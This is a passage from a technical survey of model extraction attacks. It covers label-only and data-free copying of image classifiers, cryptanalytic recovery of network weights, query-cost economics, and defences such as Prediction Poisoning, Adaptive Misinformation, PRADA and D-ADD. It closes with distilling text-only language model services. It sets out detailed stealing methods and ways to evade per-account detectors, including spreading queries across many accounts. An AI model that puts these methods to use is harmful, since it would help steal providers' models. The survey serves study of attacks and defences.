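| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

If these figures are right, the attack needs hundreds of times fewer queries than attacks that train their own generator. One reason to doubt them is that the search is supposed to maximise the entropy of the victim's output, but a hard label always has zero entropy, so the method as written gives a label-only attacker no signal to guide the search.

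The other reason is that DFME does much better in the same comparison than in other papers' tests. *DiMEx* reports 62.3 percent agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels and 85.2 percent with 100,000. In the tests by Pei and colleagues, DFME reached 12.35 percent accuracy with 250,000 queries, and Beetham and colleagues needed 20 million labels to get it to 68.40 percent. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but they can't differ by that much when the victim is usually right. Something about the set-up in *DiMEx* must have made copying much easier, and it may have helped the paper's own attack as well.

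### What counts as data-free

Researchers disagree about whether a data-free attacker may use even drawings of random shapes. Sanyal and colleagues call their attack with shapes completely data-free, and their tables also count attacks that use unrelated photographs as data-free. Beetham and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues object that using the shapes is enough to break the data-free setting. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, classifies attacks by the source of their queries. It calls an attack data-free if the attacker has no real data and trains a generator together with the copy, and it includes DFMS-HL in this group. *DiMEx* calls its attack data-free because the attacker has no images that resemble the victim's data, although the Stable Diffusion model it uses was trained on billions of captioned images.

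A rule that excludes shapes but allows Stable Diffusion would be hard to defend. Anyone can write the program that draws the shapes, and it contains no information about cats or ships. When a copy trained on these shapes correctly classifies 84.51 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, its information about what cats look like must have come from the victim. Stable Diffusion already contains that information and can generate images of a class from its name alone, so an attacker who uses it this way has something close to same-problem data, stored in a network.

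There is also a case for counting attacks that use pretrained generators as data-free. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so a realistic attacker will have it, and a definition that excludes it doesn't help a provider. Experiments that measure the danger to a provider should allow the attacker every public tool, while those that measure how much a victim's labels reveal should give the attacker as little as possible at the start. The term "data-free" covers both kinds of experiment, and the 2025 and 2026 papers compare their query counts in one table. This makes pretrained generators look like better extraction methods, when much of their advantage comes from their pretraining.

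The distinction matters most when the victim model classifies images that are rare on the web. *DiMEx* tests its attack on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, which are all common in public photographs. For the manufacturer's circuit boards, a prompt such as "a photo of a faulty board" would probably produce plausible pictures without the faults that the victim was trained to find. Neither paper tested such a task, so their results are little evidence of whether a pretrained generator helps where an attacker would need it most.

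## Recovering exact parameters from labels alone

A copy trained by imitation is only as good as the attacker's queries. An attacker can avoid this problem by treating the victim's parameters as unknowns and solving for them without any data, as with the loan model. Cryptographers developed most of these attacks and call them cryptanalytic extraction. Carlini and colleagues point out that a ReLU network resembles a block cipher, because both alternate secret linear steps with public non-linear ones.

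### A network made of flat pieces

Take a small network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and three hidden neurons. It computes a score $s$, the cat logit minus the dog logit, and answers "cat" when the score is positive:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(y), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-y), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(2x + y - 4), \quad s = 2 - h_1 - h_2 + 0.5\,h_3$$

The third neuron switches on or off along the line $2x + y = 4$, and the other two switch along the line $y = 0$. These lines cut the plane into four regions. No neuron switches within a region, so the score there is a linear function of $x$ and $y$.

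An attacker with logits can see these switches directly. Moving right along the line $y = 1$, the score stays at 1 until $x = 1.5$ and then rises with a slope of 1, although the label is "cat" throughout. The attacker has found a point $p$ where the third neuron switches. The next step is to measure how sharply the slope changes there in different directions. Shen and colleagues set out the formula, which comes from a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov:

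$$\frac{s(p + \epsilon u) + s(p - \epsilon u) - 2s(p)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $u$ is a direction and $\epsilon$ a small step. The linear parts of the score cancel, leaving only the effect of the neuron that switches. The result is 1 for a step to the right and 0.5 for a step upwards, so the neuron's two weights have the ratio 2 to 1 in size. A step in both directions at once gives 1.5, the sum, so the weights have the same sign. The formula gives the same results for weights of 2 and 1 as for weights of −2 and −1, because both produce the same change of slope.

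An attacker with labels sees only the decision boundary, which has an upper and a lower branch. The upper branch runs along $y = 2$ until $x = 1$ and then follows $y = 2x$. The lower branch runs along $y = -2$ until $x = 3$ and then follows $y = -\tfrac{2}{3}x$. The bends are at (1, 2) and (3, −2), and the line through them is $2x + y = 4$. The third neuron switches on this line, so the attacker now knows its weights and bias up to scale and sign.

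An attacker who sees only labels can't find the line $y = 0$, because the score is at least 2 everywhere on it, so the decision boundary never crosses it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack similarly can't find the weights of a neuron that doesn't affect the shape of the boundary, though they expect such neurons to be rare in normally trained networks.

### Following the boundary to its bends

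The 2020 attack recovered weights efficiently from logits but required guessing the signs, and the number of possible sign combinations doubles with each neuron. According to Carlini and colleagues, a 2024 attack removed the need to guess when logits are available. Another 2024 attack used only labels but still required guessing the signs, and the largest network it was tested on had four hidden neurons.

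Carlini and colleagues posted their own label-only attack in October 2024 and presented it at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. They describe it as the first whose queries and computing time both grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the network's size. It collects bends as follows:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels and find a boundary point between them by bisection.
2. Step away from this point in a random direction and bisect back to the boundary. The two boundary points give a direction that runs along it.
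3. Continue in that direction until the path leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent, so some neuron has switched.
4. On each side of the bend, measure the boundary's normal, which is the direction perpendicular to it. To do this, change one input value slightly and find by bisection how far each other value must move to return to the boundary.

The last step is expensive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the two normals at a single bend take more than 6,000 bisections.

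The normals matter because the slopes of the score on the two sides of a bend differ by a multiple of the switching neuron's weights. At the point (1, 2) in the example, the slopes in the $x$ and $y$ directions are (0, −1) where the neuron is off and (1, −0.5) where it is on. The difference is (1, 0.5), half of the neuron's weights. From labels, the attacker can learn the direction of each normal but not its length, so they can't subtract one from the other. They can still learn that the weights lie in the plane containing both normals.

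A second bend caused by the same first-layer neuron gives a second plane, and the weights must lie in both. With thousands of inputs, two such planes normally share only one direction, the direction of the weights. Planes from different neurons almost never share a direction, so the attacker can also sort the bends by neuron by checking whether their planes share one. With only two inputs, as in the example, every pair of normals spans the whole input space, so the attacker has to use the positions of the bends instead.

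Second-layer neurons are harder to recover, because the surface where one of them switches bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. But the surface is flat in terms of the first layer's outputs. Once attackers know the first layer completely, they can compute its outputs at every remaining bend and repeat the procedure, continuing layer by layer through the network.

Recovering some weights takes many more bends than recovering others. If a first-layer neuron is off at a bend, its output is zero, and the bend contains no information about the weight that connects the neuron to the next layer. In the network that Carlini and colleagues tested, some neurons were almost always off. A few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

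### Which side is on

Before moving to the next layer, the attacker has to determine each neuron's sign, which tells them the side of the switching surface where the neuron is on. Carlini and colleagues start at a bend and follow the boundary away from it on both sides, measuring the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the side where the neuron is on, its output changes and adds to the changes that reach later layers, so later neurons should switch sooner. They roughly estimated that values in later layers change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and measured a ratio of about 1.2.

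Any single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. If a share $p$ of the votes is correct, the number of votes needed to keep the chance of a wrong result below $\alpha$ is at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

For a 1 percent chance of error, this gives about 100 votes when 65 percent of them are correct and about 920 when 55 percent are.

### The network with 935,370 parameters

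Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The classifier was 52 percent accurate, which is normal for a network without convolutional layers. They recovered most weights to at least 18 binary digits and got every sign right. Recovering the unsigned weights took about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores, and the signs took another 8.5 hours. The earlier label-only attack would have had to try up to $2^{256}$ combinations of signs.

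These tests show that the separate steps work, but they did not attack a network through an API. The program computed the normals from the network's own parameters instead of measuring them with queries. It also assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and it left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron. The sign test started with bends and normals the program already had, and it also read the neurons' internal states to detect when they switched, according to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Carlini and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave a complete black-box attack to others.

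The missing sorting time could be very large. Carlini and colleagues thought that comparing every pair among a million bends would take weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed a sample of these comparisons at about 2.3 seconds each. At that rate, sorting 100,000 bends for the first layer alone would take 94 years. Their own, much faster comparison estimates the neuron's weights from each bend separately and checks whether two estimates point in the same direction. With it, they recovered the first layer's unsigned weights in 6.4 hours, though they too used the network's internal gradients to find the bends.

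Carlini and colleagues later added a complete attack that uses only queries. According to the 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues, the attacked network was untrained and had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. In each hidden layer, the neurons' weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and the biases kept each neuron on for about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to recover than in a trained network.

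### Neurons that almost never switch

The attack needs bends from every neuron, so a neuron that is on for practically every input is a serious obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that in deep networks such neurons can make the work required grow exponentially with the number of layers.

If a neuron is on with probability $p$, the chance that one of two random inputs turns it on and the other leaves it off is $2p(1-p)$. This switching probability is 50 percent for a neuron that is on half the time, and about two in a million for one that is off for only one input in a million. When Ito and colleagues fed random noise to 20-layer networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the lowest switching probability in each layer fell roughly exponentially with depth. Among a million bends collected from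 these networks, each neuron's share was proportional to its switching probability.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because its output is always zero, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. If the attacker ignores it, the weights recovered for the next layer are slightly wrong, and beyond a certain point collecting more bends no longer reduces the error. The error then carries into later layers.

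Ito and colleagues also propose a workaround called cross-layer extraction. If a neuron is always on, its ReLU changes nothing, so the neuron is a linear function of the previous layer. The attacker can merge it into the next layer and work out their combined effect from the bends that the next layer causes. This doesn't recover the victim's exact parameters, but the copy gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays on. The objection is therefore weaker for an attacker who only wants a working copy, because that attacker doesn't need to observe the neuron switching, which is the step that takes exponential effort.

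The measurements also used only random noise as input, and other inputs might switch some of these neurons more often. The growth occurs as networks get deeper, so we can infer little from it about a network with four hidden layers like the one Carlini and colleagues tested.

### Better sign tests

Depth also makes the signs harder to recover. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the distance test on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Between 52 and 57 percent of the votes were correct, little better than chance. In the seventh layer, 9 of the 64 signs came out wrong. One of these was the 20th most certain, so an attacker who retried the least certain signs would have to try all combinations of 45 signs, about 35 trillion, to cover it.

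Tang and colleagues, and Ito and colleagues, both replaced the distance test with one that uses the normals the attacker has already measured. On the "on" side of a bend, the normal includes the neuron's own weights as an extra component, so it should usually align more closely with them. In the small example, the squared cosine of the angle between the normal and the weights is 0.20 on the "off" side of both bends. On the "on" side, it is 0.36 at the upper bend and 0.75 at the lower one. Squaring removes the unknown sign, so the attacker can compare the two sides without knowing which is on.

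In a large network, both values are close to zero and vary from bend to bend, so the attacker again needs multiple bends. Ito and colleagues first correct for weights that cluster in similar directions, which is common after training. They calculate that about 45 bends per neuron should then be enough, compared with hundreds or a thousand for the distance test. They tried both tests on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, using the same 50 bends for each neuron in layers two to five. The new test got 506 of 510 signs right, and the distance test got 337. The new test also needs no extra queries.

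Tang and colleagues' version got about 70 percent of votes right in the deep layers. Together with a second, exact method, it recovered all 512 signs in their CIFAR-10 network. But they assumed the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and for this network they computed the normals from its parameters.

### An attack that uses only queries

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues combined their sign test with the rest of the method to produce what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The networks they attacked classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion MNIST) and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

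Without access to the victim's internals, Ito and colleagues had to deal with false neurons and missing weights. Bends caused by a later layer could pass the test for belonging to a neuron in the current layer, which produced weights for neurons that don't exist. A flat piece of the decision boundary could also be mistaken for a neuron's switching surface. They filtered out the first kind of false neuron by predicting where else its surface would cross the decision boundary and checking whether the boundary bends there. They rejected the second kind when the supposed weights lined up with normals they had already measured. Where weights were missing, they searched for bends that would reveal them or used cross-layer extraction.

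| Victim | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1 percent of random inputs. After rescaling, the difference between each hidden neuron's recovered and true weights, taken as a vector, had a length of less than 0.00001. Collecting bends used nearly all the queries, at about 265,000 per bend. For the smaller networks, which have about 13,500 parameters, the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. At Google's 2016 minimum price, copying one of these networks would have cost about $2.7 million.

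### Agreement on noise and agreement on photographs

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs whose pixels were drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. About half of the pixel values are negative, which never happens in an ordinary image. The earlier experiments with noise queries also showed that a classifier may assign most noise to a few classes, in which case even a crude copy can often agree with it.

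The missing neurons are a more specific reason for caution, because Ito and colleagues used noise to judge which neurons were almost always off and could be left out. A neuron that noise almost never switches on could respond to a particular stroke in a handwritten 7, and a copy without it might fail on those digits. However, the weights that the attack did recover are accurate for any input, unlike those of a copy trained only on noise. Agreement could well be high on real digits too, but the figures for noise don't establish that. By contrast, copies trained by imitation, such as Jagielski and colleagues' clothing copies, tend to agree with the victim less often on noise than on ordinary images.

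High agreement doesn't prove that an attacker has the victim's parameters, either. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) show that labels leave part of the output layer undetermined. As with the loan model, even a perfect label-only attack can't recover the victim's confidence scores.

Biswas and colleagues also tried to turn partly recovered weights into complete networks by training the remaining weights on the victim's labels. On two CIFAR-10 victims, their copies reached 56.40 and 58.29 percent agreement, even though their program had access to the victims' gradients, hidden values and true parameters. These figures are not comparable with those of Ito and colleagues, who used a different method and different victims, but they suggest that a partial recovery is much less useful than a complete one.

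### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

All the victim models so far were fully connected, meaning each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, often with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Max pooling adds its own bends where two of these outputs tie for largest.

Chen and colleagues gave the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer reuses its small filters across the image, which helps the attacker because bends caused at different positions all contain information about the same few weights. The attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network for reading digits, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. Those layers contain about 2,550 weights, while the networks in commercial image services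 are often thousands of times larger.

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. The method by Shen and colleagues does not, but it needs raw outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption for convolutional layers, using either logits or labels. The weights recovered from a bend are zero outside the patch of the image that the filter covers. The patch is the same size as the filter, and the spacing between patches is the distance the filter moves at each step. The attack identified the architecture of every network tested, with only a few extra queries. Keeping the architecture secret therefore protects a network less than it did when Carlini and colleagues published their attack.

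### How far an image API meets the assumptions

The remaining assumptions are harder to remove. The table compares those made in the label-only attacks of Carlini et al. and Ito et al. with what an attacker would typically face at an image service.

| The attack assumes | An image service typically |
|---|---|
| Inputs can be any real numbers | Accepts whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each colour of a pixel |
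| The network receives exactly what the attacker sends | Resizes or rescales images first |
| The victim computes with high precision | Uses 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic |
| All layers are fully connected, with ReLU | Uses convolutional layers and often other functions |
| The attacker knows the architecture | Does not disclose it |

The limit on pixel values is probably the biggest obstacle. To measure a normal, the attacker has to find very precisely how far one pixel must change to bring the image back to the boundary. But a pixel has only 256 possible values, so bisection ends after eight steps and the attacker knows the distance only to within one brightness level. The resulting errors in the normal pass into the weights, and then into every later layer.

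Low precision in the victim model causes similar problems. Carlini and colleagues note that adding digits to the calculations shrinks the rounding errors exponentially with modestly more computation, but an attacker can't increase the precision of arithmetic on the provider's servers. Their tests used 64-bit numbers.

The assumptions fit some other services better. A model that scores business records or sensor readings may accept numbers with many decimals, and it may have few enough inputs that each normal can be measured with few queries. With 20 inputs, the two normals at a bend take about 40 bisections instead of more than 6,000. An attacker would also have trouble finding similar data for these models, so an attack that needs none would be most useful there.

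## Query costs, detection and the provider's defences

At Google's 2016 minimum price, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier without data costs thousands of dollars, and exactly recovering even a small digit classifier costs millions. An attacker who only wants a working classifier could instead collect photographs and pay people to label them. Shafran and colleagues use this alternative to work out how much a query can cost before stealing stops being worthwhile.

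### When queries cost more than labels

If labelling a training set costs $L$ dollars and an attack needs $n$ queries, the attack is cheaper than labelling only when a query costs less than $L/n$. For CIFAR-10, Shafran and colleagues put $L$ at $2,400, or 4 to 5 cents per photograph. This is Amazon's price, though they name Google, whose price would be $2,000. With $L$ at $2,400, an attack with 20 million queries breaks even at $0.00012 per query, and one with 3,000 queries at $0.80.

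In 2019, Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed prices of $0.0001 per online prediction at Amazon and $0.0005 at Microsoft. The table shows what Shafran and colleagues' small example and three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier would cost at those prices.

| Attack | Queries | Break-even price | Cost at $0.0001 | Cost at $0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 3,000 | $0.80 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
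| ImageNet photographs (Atli and colleagues) | 100,000 | $0.024 | $10 | $50 |
| Generator, labels only (Sanyal and colleagues) | 8 million | $0.0003 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Generator, probabilities (Truong and colleagues) | 20 million | $0.00012 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

At Amazon's price, all four attacks cost less than labelling, though the largest saves only $400. At Microsoft's price, both attacks that use generators cost more than labelling. Providers can't stop the cheaper attacks by charging more. Microsoft would have had to charge all its customers, including honest ones, 48 times its 2019 price to make the ImageNet attack as expensive as labelling.

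Shafran and colleagues doubt that attacks with a few thousand queries steal as much as they seem to. They note that active learning research has found less impressive results in similar conditions, and they suspect the attacks succeed mostly because of the data the attacker already had.

### When the comparison misleads

The labelling side of the calculation should include the cost of collecting photographs, because a data-free attacker has none. That cost is small for pictures of cats and trucks but could be prohibitive for pictures of another company's circuit boards. The two options also produce models of different quality. Truong and colleagues' copy was about 7 percentage points less accurate than their victim model, which was trained on the labelled photographs.

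Labels cost far more when they require expertise, and Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data. If a specialist charges $5 to grade an eye scan and the attacker needs 35,000 grades, labelling costs $175,000. An attack with 20 million queries would then break even at almost 0.9 cents per query, well above the 2019 prices. But a service that replaces specialists can presumably charge more per query.

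For an attacker doing reconnaissance, labelling is not an alternative at any price, because human labels contain none of the victim's mistakes.

Queries take time as well as money. At ten queries per second, 20 million queries take 23 days, which gives the provider a chance to notice the attack and respond.

### Distorting the probabilities

The mildest defence changes the probabilities but keeps the top label, so it does not affect attackers who receive only labels. The deceptive perturbations proposed in 2018 work this way. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) found that these perturbations protected a model only slightly better than no defence, because an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top label.

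Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed a stronger distortion. The service returns a mixture

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\eta,$$

where $y$ is the true list of probabilities, $\eta$ is a misleading one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For each query, the provider's program chooses $\eta$ so that training on the answer moves the copy's weights in a direction as different as possible from the one the true answer would give.

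Suppose that for the first cat photograph, $\eta$ puts all its probability on truck. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the service returns 0.46 for cat, 0.31 for truck and 0.17 for dog, so the top label is still correct. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.39, truck becomes the top label and honest customers get a wrong answer. Mild poisoning therefore does little against an attacker who uses only labels, and poisoning strong enough to change the top label also harms honest customers.

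Orekondy and colleagues report that their defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85 with minimal impact on honest users. An error rate can grow 85-fold only if it starts below 1.2 percent, so the largest figure must come from an easy task. Kariyappa and Qureshi got less favourable results. When they increased the poisoning until the victim's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50 percent accuracy, because the poisoned probabilities remained correlated with the true ones. They also note that choosing $\eta$ requires several gradient calculations per query, which increases the computation for each answer by orders of magnitude.

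### Random wrong labels

If attackers can ignore the probabilities, a provider might falsify some of the labels instead. Suppose a two-class service returns the wrong label with probability $\rho$, independently for each query. If $\rho$ is below one half, the attacker can estimate the correct label by sending the same input repeatedly and taking the most common answer.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned this into a general result. Take an attack that chooses its own inputs and needs $q$ correct labels to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. They proved that an attacker facing random errors can succeed with probability $1-2\delta$ using

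$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. If $\rho$ is one half or more, the service is no better than a coin toss. A service that randomises its labels this way and is still useful therefore reveals enough for an attacker to learn the model.

For simple models, the extra cost is trivial. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with 64 features using 900 queries, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, the attack took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. The formula would allow about 2 million queries here (with $\delta$ at 0.01), but they used an algorithm that handles errors more efficiently than repeating every query.

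The result is much less useful for estimating the cost of stealing a large network. It multiplies $q$ but doesn't determine how large $q$ is, and the attacks on deep image classifiers come with no guarantee that any particular number of queries is enough. As a rough estimate, if an attacker needed the 8 million labels that Sanyal and colleagues used and 10 percent of answers were wrong, the formula with the same $\delta$ would give about 2 billion queries, which would cost $200,000 at Amazon's price. A real attacker might need far fewer, since a copy can still work well when some of its training labels are wrong.

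The proof also requires $\rho$ to be below one half for every input. A provider can avoid the result by giving mostly wrong answers to some inputs and correct answers to the rest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a defence that answers each query with a linear classifier newly drawn from a set of accurate ones. These classifiers disagree mainly near the decision boundary, where attackers tend to query. Attacks using carefully chosen inputs failed, but a simpler method that doesn't adapt its queries to earlier answers still recovered the model.

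### False answers to unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi's own defence, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers to inputs that look unlike the training data. Shafran and colleagues altered their victims in a similar way to measure the value of irrelevant queries, but here the aim is protection. The defence has three parts:

1. The provider trains the victim to be unsure about unfamiliar images, by showing it photographs from another collection and training it to give every class the same probability.
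2. A second network learns to give wrong answers. Its training penalises it for assigning probability to the correct class.
3. For each query, the service checks the victim's highest probability $m$ against a threshold $\tau$ and gives the false answer a weight of $1/(1+e^{1000(m-\tau)})$.

The factor of 1,000 makes the weight of the false answer change abruptly near the threshold. The weight is about 0.00005 when $m$ is 0.01 above the threshold and nearly 1 when $m$ is 0.01 below it. With a threshold of 0.7, the clear cat photograph would get a true answer, but the first photograph, with a probability of 0.660, would get a false one even if an honest customer sent it.

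Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, lowers the accuracy of copies by up to 40 percent and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5 percent. In their most striking comparison, on a classifier for 17 kinds of flower, it held the copy to 14.3 percent accuracy, compared with 63.6 percent under Prediction Poisoning. But both defences also lowered the original model's accuracy for honest users by about 7 points, from 98.2 percent to about 91 percent.

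*Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which attacks these defences using only labels, shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. As the threshold rose, the victim's accuracy fell from 91.56 percent to 91.23 percent, then to 89.10 and 85.14 percent. Under the stronger of two Prediction Poisoning settings, the victim's accuracy was 89.45 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether Adaptive Misinformation works when the service returns only labels. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as not applicable. But the defence's false answers change the top label, so an attacker can't recover the model's original answer by discarding the probabilities. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, attackers who queried with unrelated photographs got worse copies by training on labels alone than by training on the altered probabilities. With another attack, which makes small changes to a few original images, labels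 sometimes gave the better copy.

The defence depends on the attacker's images being unlike those the classifier was trained on. Someone who queries a photo classifier with ordinary pictures of cats and trucks will mostly get the model's true predictions, as a paying customer would.

### Watching each account

A provider can also look for patterns across a customer's queries. *PRADA*, the 2018 paper mentioned earlier for comparing labels and probabilities, proposed a detector of the same name. For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the customer's nearest stored query with the same predicted class. For ordinary queries, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks make new images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector applies a standard statistical test for a bell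 curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

In the original tests, the detector caught attacks that altered a few real digits after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from real images to synthetic ones. It took about 5,500 queries to catch an attack that began with random inputs. It raised no false alarms on digits. On traffic signs, the detector missed one attack at the settings that worked for every simulated customer. A stricter setting caught it but raised many false alarms for a customer that sent successive pictures of the same sign from an approaching car. The detector needs 1 to 30 megabytes of memory per customer.

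The detector works much less well against attackers who send unrelated photographs. Mei and colleagues compared it with their own detector by setting each to accept 95 percent of honest queries and counting how many of the attacker's queries it accepted.

| Victim | Honest queries | Attacker's queries | Accepted by PRADA | Accepted by Mei and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 0.03% |
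| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 4.8% |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 5.7% |

In the first row, PRADA does no better than accepting 95 percent of all queries at random. Photographs from a single collection vary naturally, even if they are unrelated to the victim's task, so the distances between them look normal. PRADA is therefore a threat mainly to attackers who build synthetic queries from earlier ones.

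*DiMEx* reports a similar weakness when the attack uses images from Stable Diffusion. PRADA lowered the attack's success rate from 84.9 to 61.2 percent, while a new detector, which looks for queries that drift steadily in one direction, lowered it to 21.6 percent. The new detector reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.4 percent and PRADA by 2.1 percent. These numbers are weak evidence, given the doubts about the paper's other results.

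### Comparing an account with the training data

Mei and colleagues' detector asks whether an account's recent queries resemble the victim's training data. It keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account, in the form of the numbers that the victim's final layer receives, called features. It groups them by predicted class and compares the mean and spread of each group with those of the training images in that class. For a single feature, the distance would be

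$$d = (\mu_{\text{train}} - \mu_{\text{account}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{train}} - \sigma_{\text{account}})^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for training cats, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for an account's supposed cats, $d$ is 4 + 1 = 5. The detector uses a version of this formula for many features at once and averages over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each. If the result is above a threshold, the service returns a random answer. Mei and colleagues call the whole defence D-ADD.

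A provider can detect an attack more easily from a group of queries than from a single query. An honest customer may send an odd photograph of a cat, and an attacker's image may happen to look like a cat, but 32 queries together show more clearly where an account's images come from.

The table shows the accuracy of copies in Mei and colleagues' tests. The first attack is Knockoff Nets with probabilities, and the second is Sanyal and colleagues' label-only attack with a generator. MeCo is a 2023 defence that randomises the victim's inputs without trying to detect attackers.

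| Victim | Knockoff Nets, no defence | Adaptive Misinformation | D-ADD | Label-only attack, no defence | MeCo | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.2% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 12.4% | 89.0% | 80.5% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 3.2% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 2.9% |
| Flowers | 82.4% | 27.2% | 6.9% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 5.6% |

D-ADD reduced the accuracy of every copy to roughly that of guessing, whether the attack used labels or probabilities. Adaptive Misinformation protected the flower classifier well, the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers only moderately, and the CIFAR-100 classifier not at all. MeCo had little effect against the label-only attack except on CIFAR-10 and flowers. Against an attack that used probabilities and a generator, though, it had lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy from 91.1 to 77.3 percent.

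The defence seems to affect honest users only slightly. The victim models lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy, and each query took less than 5 milliseconds longer. But Mei and colleagues measured accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data. Customers with different cameras or subjects could trigger the detector more often and get random labels. The last row of the detection table is a better guide to this risk because it uses STL-10 photographs as the honest queries. A threshold that rejects 5 percent of those photographs lets through 5.7 percent of the attacker's queries.

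Like PRADA, D-ADD judges each account separately, so an attacker with many accounts is harder to catch. Both papers acknowledge this, and that an attacker might also disguise the queries as ordinary traffic. *PRADA* estimates that this would take three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Mei and colleagues found that D-ADD still worked when the attacker mixed in some original images. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs among the queries, the copy reached 27.5 percent accuracy under D-ADD, compared with 89.4 percent without the defence.

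The same attacker would do better to send only the 5,000 original photographs. A copy trained on those alone reached 70.5 percent without any defence, and D-ADD is designed to answer such queries correctly. The STL-10 photographs pose the same problem, because the tests count them as honest traffic but an attacker could download and send them too. Mei and colleagues state that honest queries must resemble the training data more than the attacker's do. Like Shafran and colleagues, they argue that an attacker with enough suitable data would hardly need to steal the model, but this leaves out an attacker who has the photographs but not the labels.

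## Language model services that return only text

### Tokens as labels

A language model is a classifier too. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its input is all the text so far. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A service can return only the text, or the text and some of these probabilities.

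A text-only service resembles a photo classifier that returns hard labels. Each token is a label whose input is the prompt plus the text before that token, so one query with a 500-token answer gives the attacker 500 labelled examples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a label can carry up to 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for the ten-class photo service. Most tokens carry far less, because a copy already trained on the language can predict them, such as "America" after "the United States of".

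The attacker chooses only the prompt, and the victim writes the rest of each input. The copy therefore learns how to continue the victim's text and gets no correction when its own text goes wrong. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a way to train on the copy's own answers, with feedback on every token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models swapped:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

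The attacker would need the victim's probabilities for the tokens that the copy chose, but a text-only service doesn't return probabilities. The attacker can still ask the victim to grade the copy's answer in words, but that gives one verdict per answer instead of a number per token.

### Where text reveals more than hard labels

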